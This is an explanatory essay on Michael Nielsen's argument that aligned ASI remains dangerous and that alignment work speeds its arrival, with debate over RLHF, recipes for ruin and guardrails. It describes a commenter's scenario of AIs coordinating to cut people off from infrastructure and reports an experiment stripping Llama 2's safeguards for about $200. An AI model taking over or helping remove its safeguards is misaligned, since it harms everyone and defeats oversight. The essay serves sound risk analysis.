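# Michael Nielsen's "ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal"

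## What does the essay argue, and why did Nielsen write it?

*ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* (2025) is an essay by the physicist Michael Nielsen about the danger that artificial superintelligence (ASI) may pose to humanity. Nielsen thinks the danger comes from the power ASI would confer, whoever or whatever holds it, so keeping ASI under human control would not by itself make people safe. Most other writing on the danger concerns machines that escape human control. He also thinks much of the technical work on making AI controllable brings the danger closer.

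### The author and the history of the essay

Nielsen became known for his work in quantum computing, co-wrote the field's best-known textbook, and later became a leader of the open science movement. From 2011 to 2015 he worked mainly on AI and wrote a book about neural networks. Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, credit the book with helping to draw them into the field. Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then stopped working on neural networks and declined any further involvement.

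Nielsen told the economist Tyler Cowen that he left AI partly because he had doubts about pursuing human-level AI, but mainly because the field had become fashionable and would attract plenty of people and money without him (*Michael Nielsen on Collaboration, Quantum Computing, and Civilization's Fragility*, Conversations with Tyler, 2024). At the time he considered existential risk a concern, though probably a distant one, and his neural-network book mentions it only in passing.

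Nielsen's worry grew later, and *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a personal crisis that began in the second half of the 2010s, during which he thought about changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist, or taking the book offline. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a non-profit whose motto is "The future, faster", and his home page, *Michael Nielsen's notebook*, lists existential risks first among his subjects.

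The 2025 essay had two long predecessors. Nielsen published the first, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, on September 18, 2023, after several months of reading and conversation. He wrote it as an imaginary interview because he felt an essay would imply more confidence than the subject allowed. The "wise optimist" essay followed on December 1, 2024. He wrote the 2025 essay for a talk, and it is dated April 14 (April 18 on his home page). On June 3, 2025 (a note on the page misprints the year as 2035), he added a long postscript after his friend Andy Matuschak asked him for the best critiques of his own argument.

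In 2023 Nielsen called himself "genuinely torn" about practical alignment work. He thought it might be the only route to safe systems, but that it might also hasten a bad outcome while hardly improving the odds of a good one. He called this the alignment dilemma. By the postscript he had lost most of this hesitation, and wrote that, at the margin, it almost never makes sense to work on the kind of safety that companies already have commercial reasons to supply.

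### What the terms mean

Nielsen uses "ASI" to mean a system that can quickly learn to far outperform intelligent people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and that also has considerable ability to act in the physical world. The definition excludes games such as noughts and crosses, which people already play about as well as possible. He assumes that somebody has built such a system, so he can leave aside when that will happen and whether today's language models will lead to it.

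Existential risk is a risk of human extinction. Nielsen uses "xrisk" more loosely, to also cover catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. This much broader definition helps his argument, because an example that makes a terrible pandemic plausible may do little to make extinction plausible.

Alignment is technical work meant to make an AI system do what its makers or users intend and refuse what people judge harmful. The refusals come from guardrails, the training and filters that make a system turn down dangerous requests. Loss of control, which Nielsen calls "rogue ASI", is the scenario in which a superintelligence pursues its own ends and people can no longer stop it.

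### The argument in six steps

The talk is a series of replies to an imagined sceptic, so the reasoning comes out in pieces. Here is the argument in order.

1. Deep understanding of the world is dual use, meaning that it serves beneficial and destructive ends alike. Quantum mechanics made semiconductors and much of modern medicine possible, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. The history is a matter of fact. That every deep science must come with a dark side is a generalization from it.

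2. ASI would speed up discovery, and with it the discovery of dangerous technologies. The worst case is what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. This step is an empirical prediction, and it needs two things to hold: such technologies must exist, and an ASI must be able to find them. The 2023 notes concede real limits on the second. Nobody could deduce from pure theory that human bodies run on DNA, because that is an accident of history which somebody has to observe. Nielsen expects pure thought to get much further in fields that already have accurate theories.

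3. Dangerous capabilities spread, whoever controls the first systems. AI consists mostly of ideas, ideas travel, and computing power gets cheaper. By 2023, Nielsen noted, small open-source groups on modest budgets were getting better results than GPT-3, which a few years before had taken a large team and a lot of money. This too is empirical. He allows one exception, in which a single organization with an aligned ASI rises to total dominance before anyone else catches up.

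4. Alignment does not remove those capabilities. One company can build a system that refuses dangerous requests, but armies, intelligence agencies and some open-source groups will want systems that don't. How durable guardrails are is something people can test. Nielsen adds a conceptual point: "understand reality" is a fixed target, whereas the meaning of "aligned" shifts with social consensus, so the unrestricted system will always be easier to build.

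5. Alignment work makes ASI arrive sooner, because it turns unruly systems into products that customers, investors and governments will accept. His main example is RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the training method that made ChatGPT polite enough to sell. This is a causal claim about recent history, and nobody can rerun that history without RLHF to check it.

6. So alignment is a subsidiary goal, and the primary goal is a world that is safe with ASI in it. Nielsen compares an ambitious swimmer with weak arms. Stronger arms will help, up to a point, but a swimmer who trains only the arms ends up a poor swimmer. This last step is a judgement about priorities.

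The essay's conclusion has a mild and a strong version. The mild version, that aligned systems are not enough, follows from the first four steps, and few alignment researchers would dispute it. Nielsen reports in *Which Future?* that when he puts the argument to them, they usually answer that governance and policy need work too. The strong version is that much alignment work has done net harm. In the postscript, Nielsen writes that many of the people doing this work at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction, or something about as bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. The strong version depends on step 5 and on the time lost mattering more than whatever alignment work has done to prevent loss of control. Nielsen doesn't quantify either effect, so for now the comparison rests on his judgement.

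### Why informed people disagree

Nielsen opens the talk with the puzzle that distinguished people hold opposite views on whether existential risk from ASI is worth worrying about. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman on the worried side, and Andrew Ng and Marc Andreessen on the other. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in March 2024, gives an idea of how far apart the two sides are. The institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the risk. The concerned experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

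Nielsen thinks most of the disagreement over whether artificial superintelligence poses an existential risk is sincere and comes from how much proof people ask for. Some want direct evidence of catastrophe before they take the idea seriously. Others, including Nielsen, will act on rough arguments and toy models (deliberately simplified pictures of how things might go). He finds it too glib to put the disagreement down to self-interest, such as worried people's desire for attention and grants or sceptics' desire to get rich. Hinton and others gave up large sums they could have made building AI, and sceptics have a stronger interest in staying alive than in money.

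Nielsen compares the dispute over ASI risk to early climate science. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the planet. A few years later Knut Ångström concluded from absorption measurements that the effect would be slight. Both were serious scientists, but they trusted different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus came in the 1980s and 1990s. The comparison shows that such a dispute can be honest and last for decades, but not which side will turn out to be right. Nielsen picked a case where the worried side was right, but it was wrong about the "population bomb", a fear he grew up with. He also acknowledges that climate researchers could improve their models against observations, whereas an ASI would by definition do things that people can't foresee.

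Nielsen also thinks people's professions shape their intuitions about the risk. In his experience, physicists and chemists have a feel for how much power matter contains. Economists mostly lack it, just as physicists tend to have poor instincts about scarcity. He describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who thought it extremely unlikely that there are easy, undiscovered means of mass destruction. Nielsen thought it likely, and neither could prove their view. The theory is attractive, but if training in physics produces the intuition, then the fact that Nielsen, a physicist, has it is weak evidence that it is correct.

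Nielsen returns to incentives at the end. He expects AI to do mostly good for some years, so the people who worry will keep looking wrong while the people who build it gain money and status. This can shift beliefs towards the builders' side without anyone lying. The argument is plausible, but in the 2025 text he applies it almost entirely to sceptics and the staff of AI companies. In the 2023 notes he was more even-handed, and described people in general as choosing sides by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest".

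### The three persuasion paradoxes

In the same notes Nielsen gave a reason why better arguments have not settled the matter. He listed three "persuasion paradoxes".

The first is that the most convincing case for a catastrophe would be a detailed, workable description of how to cause one, and publishing that would create the danger. For this reason, he later cut a passage about specific pathogens from the published text of his 2026 talk. The second is that a strong enough argument changes what people do and so prevents the outcome it predicts. If someone had proved around 1940 that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build one. The third is that any route to disaster that people can describe in detail doesn't need superhuman intelligence, so nobody can describe in advance a route that only an ASI could think of.

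Nielsen remarks that all three paradoxes hold whether the worry is "well-founded or total baloney". If careful people would withhold the details of a real danger, and there would be no details to give if the danger were not real, then the absence of details is about equally likely either way and should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. A sceptic's objection that "you have no concrete scenario" is therefore weaker than he thinks. But the paradoxes don't support the worried side either. They explain why its evidence is thin without adding to it, so its positive case must come from somewhere else.

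The two paradoxes also rule out less than they first appear to. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein got around the first by privately bringing President Roosevelt a detailed case about fissionable materials and chain reactions, an example that Nielsen himself uses as a contrast. Scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, publicly explained in the journal *Science* why the work was dangerous, and gave it up. The second paradox means only that a successful warning will later look like a false alarm, which doesn't stop anyone from making a strong argument.

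The third remains, and in 2024 he treated it as the most serious barrier. It is a bigger problem for stories in which a machine outwits everyone than for Nielsen's own argument, which is largely about weapons that people can already partly imagine.

In 2023, Nielsen said that the arguments on both sides "aren't very good", and compared the subject to the foundations of quantum mechanics, where very able people also get stuck. He is firmer in the 2025 essay, where he says that anyone building human-level AI has a moral obligation to investigate the risk seriously and to act on it, even if that requires personal sacrifice. The two statements are consistent, because a danger this large can deserve investigation long before anyone has shown that it is real.

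### Two readings that Nielsen rejects

A survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), gives a partial check on Nielsen's diagnosis. Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters, with one group seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Overall, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival.

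This fits Nielsen's complaint that many sceptics have never engaged with the best arguments. But only about a tenth of those invited replied, and people may have read the literature because they were already worried. The clusters are more informative, because the experts in them differ over control: whether AI will have goals of its own, and whether people can always switch it off. That is partly because none of the questionnaire's nine statements asked about people doing harm with an AI that works as intended. Still, Field took the statements from interviews in which AI researchers had responded to the standard arguments for existential risk, so control does seem to be what experts argue about.

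Nielsen thinks that whether ASI will go rogue is the wrong thing to argue about. Some readers wrongly take him to mean that it won't. He denies this, and spends part of the talk answering people who call the scenario far-fetched. He argues that companies will build systems with goals of their own because such systems sell, and that these systems will be hard to switch off once powerful interests depend on them. But he objects to making the whole case for ASI risk depend on this scenario, because people who find it incredible then dismiss the risk entirely, and people who believe it go to work on alignment.

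Others conclude that he is worried only about misuse, meaning people who do harm with an obedient system. He rejects this as well, though he concedes in a footnote to the postscript that the description is "in some sense literally true", and in 2023 he had openly wished for more attention to misuse and less to hostile machines. He argues that misuse can't be treated separately from the danger of a rogue ASI. A person with an obedient ASI could probably do enormous damage with any capability that would let a rogue one take over the world. The techniques that keep a system under its owner's control also work just as well for an owner who means harm, and they make the system a better product, which gives companies a reason to build stronger ones sooner.

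## Why would a superintelligence that obeys people still be dangerous?

To show how an obedient ASI could be misused, Nielsen imagines a doomsday cult member asking one to design a virus that combines the worst traits of several known diseases, and to help the cult make and release it. He uses the example to work through common objections rather than to prove the danger. The obvious first objection is that the ASI would refuse.

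### Will guardrails hold?

Nielsen agrees that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini refuse dangerous requests with some success. But he thinks somebody will always want a system that doesn't refuse them, because nobody can cleanly separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge. Scientists who want to deliver gene therapies with viruses, for example, have to learn to control properties that also matter in a weapon. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen compares this to a dial. People who learn to turn it one way can often turn it the other way. He admits that this is only a rule of thumb and doesn't fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction. He thinks it is an empirical question about the universe whether deeper understanding tends to do more good or more harm.

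Nielsen also argues that alignment, unlike understanding reality, is a shifting target. A system's understanding can be checked against nature, but people disagree about what the system should refuse, and they change their minds. Elon Musk has called for a "TruthGPT" that would try to understand the universe.

The asymmetry is weakest for the worst weapons. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help a cult kill millions, though people disagree about what it may say about politics. The cult also needs a system that has no guardrails but still follows instructions, which takes alignment work too, because a system that only understands reality might ignore the cult.

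Nielsen's argument is stronger when he points to the number of developers. A refusal only stops people who have no other system to use. His example in 2025 was the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models seemed to him to have few or no guardrails on biology, though his evidence was a video that is no longer public.

People can also remove a model's safeguards if its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Seventeen people, from complete novices to graduate students in biology, played terrorists who were open about their intentions. They spent one to three hours asking two versions of Meta's Llama 2, side by side, how to obtain a dangerous virus. The ordinary version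 almost always refused, while a version with its safeguards removed almost always tried to help. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, compared with the estimated $5 million Meta spent training the original.

None of the participants learned enough to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The experiment is good evidence that guardrails on an open model of that time were cheap to remove, but poor evidence about how much AI helps, because the researchers had no comparison group with only a search engine and nobody did any laboratory work. They had also chosen a virus that they thought very unlikely to spread today. Nielsen quotes their conclusion that releasing the weights of future models will spread the means to make biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded". The experiment could illustrate this forecast but not prove it. Llama 2 was also weak by the standards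 of 2026, so its failures don't show that current models are safe.

Some developers have since tried leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The Arc Institute did this in 2025 with Evo 2, an openly released model trained on about 128,000 genomes. It excluded viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells, and Nielsen reports that the model does extremely badly when asked for a virus that infects people. He is nearly certain that others could quickly undo the exclusion, and Evo 2's developers warned that this might be possible. He expects people to try, because gene therapy needs the excluded kinds of virus. This is a reasonable prediction, but he doesn't point to anyone who has done it.

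### Could the weapon exist, and couldn't anyone look it up?

Another objection is that biology may not allow such a virus. Nielsen concedes that nobody knows, but replies that nature already has viruses with each of the traits, that scientists are getting better at combining them, and that researchers once accidentally made an animal virus far deadlier. This makes a terrible weapon plausible, though one virus may not be able to have all the traits at once. Nielsen adds that a virus that killed "only" half of humanity would be small comfort, since war and failing infrastructure would kill many of the survivors. That's true, but the argument here depends partly on his broad use of "existential risk". Biologists he has talked to disagree about whether AI will ever design viruses from scratch.

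Nielsen argues that an ASI could help people build weapons even if it learned only from public information. Much of an outstanding scientist's work is combining findings that others have published, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, outdid human experts after training on public data. A superintelligence should be able to do the same for a weapon. He grants that, for early AI systems, it was fair to object that the information was already public. Gopal and colleagues argue more modestly that people ask AI for things they could find elsewhere because it saves effort, and that how easy something looks affects whether people try it.

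To find out how much this matters for today's systems, researchers would have to compare novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet. They should preferably do this in a real laboratory, because a novice with perfect written instructions may still fail to carry them out.

### Does anyone want the end of the world?

Some people want to cause an apocalypse, and Nielsen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in 1987. By the mid-1990s it had recruited more than 10,000 people, many of them educated and some with scientific expertise. Its leaders at first only predicted an apocalypse, but after a failed attempt to win political power in 1990, they set out to cause one. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. According to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough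 nerve gas to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands.

That gap between millions and dozens supports Nielsen's worry that ASI would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". But it also suggests that having a weapon isn't enough, and advice from a machine might not fix everything else that went wrong for Aum. Aum's members also expected to be among a chosen few survivors. They are evidence that some people want to kill most of humanity, but a weapon that killed everyone would have defeated their purpose. Nielsen says that other apocalyptic groups intended to die too, though he gives no examples.

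### Recipes for ruin

The cult story raises a more general question, which Nielsen posed in his 2023 notes. He asks readers to set AI aside and imagine asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare build a device that destroys the world. Nielsen calls this a recipe for ruin, and he also uses the term for a technology that would kill, say, more than 90% of people. Whether such a recipe exists depends on physics and existing technology, so a sceptic can't settle the question by saying that ASI won't be very clever. Whether an ASI could find one is a separate question.

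Nielsen argues that some processes spread by themselves once started, so a little effort can cause far more destruction than many people think possible. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a single crystal of a fictional kind of ice freezes all the oceans. Some people object that if such a thing were possible, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that a designer can reach arrangements of molecules that chance never would. Something a little like Vonnegut's disaster happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen and very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. This shows that a self-spreading process can ruin a planet for its inhabitants, but not that anyone could design a fast one cheaply.

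Nielsen then lists four things that people might hope for:

1. No recipe for ruin exists.
2. If one does exist, an ASI can't find it.
3. If an ASI finds it, guardrails keep people from learning it.
4. If people get past the guardrails, nobody is both willing and able to use it.

Nielsen strongly doubts all four hopes. Any one of them would be enough to prevent disaster, so a recipe leads to disaster only if all four fail. Someone who gave each an independent 50% chance of failing would still put the overall risk at about 6%, which is high for the end of humanity. Guardrails affect only the third hope.

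In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sharmake defends the first hope for most technologies. Sharmake thinks only biotechnology and perhaps nanotechnology could yield a recipe for ruin, unless physicists are deeply wrong about the laws of nature. Sharmake's reason is that, with an aligned ASI's help, people would probably build Dyson swarms (vast collections of structures orbiting a star) within 100 years, and communities that far apart could cut themselves off from a disaster elsewhere.

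This doesn't help people on Earth in the meantime, and one biological recipe would be enough. But Sharmake may well be right about the other fields. Apart from rogue ASI, the only non-biological candidate in Nielsen's essay is a cheap nuclear weapon, which he says wouldn't directly be an existential risk. If the danger is mostly biological, defenders at least know which field to watch.

### How Bostrom's hypothesis differs

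Nielsen calls the idea that recipes for ruin exist the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, a name he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's broader version, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

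In his postscript, Nielsen correctly says that his version of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is stricter than Bostrom's because it requires the technology to be cheap and easy. But he wrongly describes Bostrom's version as being about a technology that "inevitably ends humanity". Bostrom's hypothesis includes catastrophes far short of extinction, and whether they happen depends on how people govern themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

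Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and a recipe for ruin is an extreme case of just one of them, which he calls "easy nukes". Civilization could also be vulnerable because:

- a new weapon rewards whichever power strikes first;
- a great many people each do a little damage, as in a much worse version of global warming;
- a technology carries a hidden danger that nobody notices in time.

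Nielsen's argument would be stronger with this broader version. When sceptics say it's enough to watch the few people who want to blow up the world, he replies that many people want power over others. But those people have no use for a weapon that kills everyone. The danger from them is an arms race, which can happen without cheap weapons or anyone who wants to destroy the world. By 2026, Nielsen had moved in this direction, writing that it's better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true.

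### What guardrails are worth: an illustration

The illustrative numbers below are not Nielsen's. They build on Bostrom's argument that if each person has a small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, then among enough people someone will want to.

Suppose a recipe for ruin exists, a million people have access to it, and each has a one in ten million chance per year of using it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person uses it in a given year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. If guardrails limited access to 10,000 people, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

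| People with access | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

So guardrails can reduce the risk a great deal even if some people get access to unguarded systems. But they help less as that access spreads. If the number of people with access starts at 10,000 and doubles every year, it passes a million within seven years, and the yearly risk is then as high as it would have been without guardrails. The total risk over those seven years is about 12%, compared with 50% if a million people had had access from the start. Guardrails of this kind delay the danger, and the value of the delay depends on how people use the time.

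The calculation also assumes that guardrails keep out dangerous and harmless people in equal proportion, which is unlikely. If guardrails mostly stop people who are idle or curious, the 10,000 who get through will be the most determined. If those people are ten times as likely as the average person to use the recipe, the yearly risk would be 1%. If only vetted people get access, the calculation overstates the risk.

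### Can institutions respond in time?

Skeptics can reply that people will stop the cult by other means, which Nielsen calls "the best skeptical response of all." Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen orders for genetic material, and the police and intelligence services can look for plotters, perhaps with ASIs of their own. Nielsen admits that people have usually dealt with new technology this way, and that for every failure such as asbestos or leaded petrol there are thousands of successes. He expects this approach to keep working in the short term.

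Nielsen also worries that ASI will improve faster than institutions can adapt, and that some attacks are much easier to launch than to defend against. He recalls Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. But a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, points out that physicists had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction well before fission was discovered. The commenter argues that an ASI should be at least as good as those physicists at foreseeing dangers, so its makers could align it never to develop technologies that institutions can't keep up with. That might work for every ASI whose makers choose to do this.

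In a recent software emergency, the response came more or less in time. PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a security team called Calif, with some help from AI, worked out how to attack websites through two flaws that were more than a decade old. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. Months of confidential work followed to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on October 21.

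The secret mostly held. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on October 17 and that mass activity began shortly after the release. But nine days after the release, Whittaker wrote that the wave of mass hacks he had expected had not come. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. That question is hard to settle because a successful response leaves little damage. Whittaker partly credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit, and many servers still had no fix.

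The case is encouraging, but it went well largely because the people who first worked out the attack wanted to prevent it and had months to prepare. Defenders would have fewer options against a biological attack once it had begun. A hosting company can fix its servers in bulk or take them offline, but nobody can do that with people. Gopal and colleagues note that Covid variants spread around the world in weeks, while countermeasures took over a year to develop and distribute. A biological attack is easier to catch in preparation, though. A hacker needs only a computer, whereas someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the authorities can watch for at least some of these.

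### Loss of control as a special case

Nielsen's argument also covers the more familiar fear that an ASI will escape human control. In *Which Future?*, he calls this "a special case" and describes ASI itself as "a kind of recipe for ruin". He sees the underlying danger as destructive power that nobody can defend against.

This doesn't quite fit Nielsen's own definition, because a recipe for ruin is cheap and, as he admits in the postscript, the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive. He believes this affects the argument only slightly, since cheap ASIs would eventually follow, but it may matter more than he thinks. As long as only a few companies and governments can afford an ASI, a cult can't have its own, and anyone who sells the cult access can monitor its requests. During that period, the main dangers are the ASI itself and its owners, and alignment directly protects against the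 ASI.

The LessWrong commenter argues that an AI could destroy people without any special technology. AIs could come to run more and more of the world's infrastructure and ordinary robots, then one day act together to cut people off from what they need to live. The commenter expects Nielsen to reply that the AI is then the destructive technology, but thinks this reply stretches a hypothesis that is about things people can deploy with few resources.

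That is a fair criticism of Nielsen's strict version. Bostrom's version could cover the case, since it includes expensive technologies that powerful actors have reasons to use despite the risk to everyone else. But the remedies would still differ, because screening orders for genetic material would not stop a takeover by ordinary robots.

Nielsen says that whether ASI gets out of control is not fundamental to whether it poses an existential risk or to how to avert one. Another commenter agrees about the risk but not about how to avert it. If people can control ASI, the commenter argues, the best plan is for companies and countries to coordinate its development. If they can't, the options are quite different, such as pausing or trying to make sure that an uncontrolled ASI is at least benevolent. The commenter is right, and anyone choosing between these plans needs at least a rough idea of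 whether control is possible.

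## Does alignment work bring the danger closer?

Alignment research is one way people might learn whether they can control an ASI. But Nielsen thinks much of it also makes ASI arrive sooner, because an AI system that behaves well is easier to sell. If he is right, some alignment researchers have been adding to the danger they set out to reduce.

### From good behaviour to a race

When a well-behaved system sells, investors fund the company and its rivals to build stronger ones. Other people can also adapt the alignment techniques to their own aims. For example, Elon Musk's Grok uses RLHF, as ChatGPT and Claude do, but its developer tuned it differently, and an army or an intelligence agency could do the same. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen adds a feedback loop in which market demand leads more people to train as alignment specialists, their work helps AI spread, and that creates jobs for still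 more specialists.

Nielsen's main example is RLHF, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, began developing the method in the mid-2010s. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

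Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen wrote in 2023 that if ChatGPT had been as badly behaved as Tay, newspapers would still be covering AI on their inside pages. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so the controls are part of what makes nuclear weapons a threat. He therefore rejects the usual division between safety work and capabilities work, and considers most practical alignment work to be both.

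Tay shows that the public will not put up with a vile chatbot. It is less useful for judging how much RLHF mattered, because more than six years of progress separate it from ChatGPT. A better comparison is between ChatGPT and what OpenAI would have released without RLHF.

### Safety that companies already pay for

Nielsen calls most alignment work "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies provide because it serves their short-term commercial interest. Airline crashes, for example, are immediate and obvious, and they cost the industry a fortune, so deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single thing he would change. The man said that rear-facing seats would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate them. Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos,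 or falls on other people, as with air pollution.

This leads to Nielsen's rule that people should avoid safety work the market already pays for. The rule applies "at the margin", to what one more person should do. Companies will always find somebody to do profitable work, so one more recruit adds little. That recruit would do more good in areas that no company has a reason to fund, such as governance. Nielsen says in a footnote that a safe world with ASI in it will still need aligned ASIs.

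The rule is more definite than his "alignment dilemma" of 2023. He worried then that avoiding such work makes it harder to learn anything, because people find out they are wrong by experimenting on real systems and can easily fool themselves if they only theorize. He also regretted that the dilemma divides people who ought to be allies. The later rule doesn't remove either problem.

In a footnote, Nielsen imagines someone paying every aspiring swimmer enormous sums to do bicep curls, which would produce big biceps and bad swimmers. The analogy fairly describes how good pay can draw talent to one part of a problem. It doesn't cover his more serious accusation, which is that alignment work makes the danger arrive sooner.

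Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the odds of extinction or a comparable catastrophe by hastening ASI, though he badly hopes that he is "an ignorant boor and totally wrong". He suspects that they believe in the primacy of alignment partly because the companies select for beliefs that suit the market. The companies may do so, but that wouldn't make the belief false.

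The accusation combines four questions:

- Does alignment work speed up AI at all?
- How much does it do so, compared with what would have happened anyway?
- Is it worse for ASI to arrive earlier?
- Does alignment work add more risk than it removes?

### How much time did RLHF cost?

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that alignment work speeds up AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) accepts that his own work did, but thinks the effect was small. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, from 2017 to 2020, sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years. That may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

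He argues that safety researchers are a small part of the field, and that most of them aren't trying to make AI more capable. He adds that developers could have got nearly the same results as RLHF by training models to imitate good examples, and that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF.

In the comments on the essay, Christiano added that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". He thought that if nobody had adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well.

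One critic in the same comments strongly disagreed. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also thought no rival lab had its own version except Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

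The two were closer on the numbers than they first seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano readily accepted that. He estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic thought the $10 billion would be perhaps three to five times as effective as other AI investment at hastening human-level AI, and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had changed the race far more.

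The evidence about RLHF was messy. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest, while another commenter found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation than the earlier model. But the models may also have differed in ways other than RLHF. The critic also pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's hostile Bing chatbot, as a product that was "economically unviable" without RLHF. This would be good evidence if he had known how Microsoft trained Sydney, but he was relying on another writer's guess.

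Nielsen wrote in 2023 that Christiano was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten ASI, and in 2026 he called Christiano's essay "thoughtful but unconvincing". He argues that each generation of stronger systems will need better alignment before society accepts it, so the effect of one product understates the total. This is a good point, and Christiano himself expected RLHF to become more important commercially. But Nielsen offers no estimate of his own, and the total effect of repeated small accelerations might still be small.

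Nielsen's account of the market also weakens his accusation. He says that Tay's failure gave companies a reason to develop techniques such as RLHF, though Christiano had first written about the idea in 2015, before Tay, and for safety reasons. If the market would have produced these techniques anyway, safety researchers sped up their arrival only a little. The easier alignment researchers are to replace, the better Nielsen's career advice looks, but the less harm each can have done, so the accusation fits pioneers better than the many people who joined later.

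### Is earlier worse?

Nielsen wants more time because institutions change slowly. Christiano thinks the time gained by holding back RLHF would not have been very useful, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly, with more room to increase spending. He would rather reach dangerous systems when a training run already costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion and companies can quickly spend ten times as much. He also expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, and thinks an extra week in 2018 was worth little because so few people were working on the risk.

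Another commenter replied that it would be better still if people used the delay to decide not to rush ahead. The commenter added that more capable AI would help reckless people as well as safety researchers. Christiano's argument assumes that the catching up will happen.

ChatGPT also alarmed people who could do something about the danger, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years, until ChatGPT made this impossible and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks. If OpenAI had released it later, he might have changed his mind later. Alarming him sooner was a benefit of the acceleration, but ChatGPT also started what Nielsen calls "a furious race to ASI".

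### Does alignment remove more risk than it adds?

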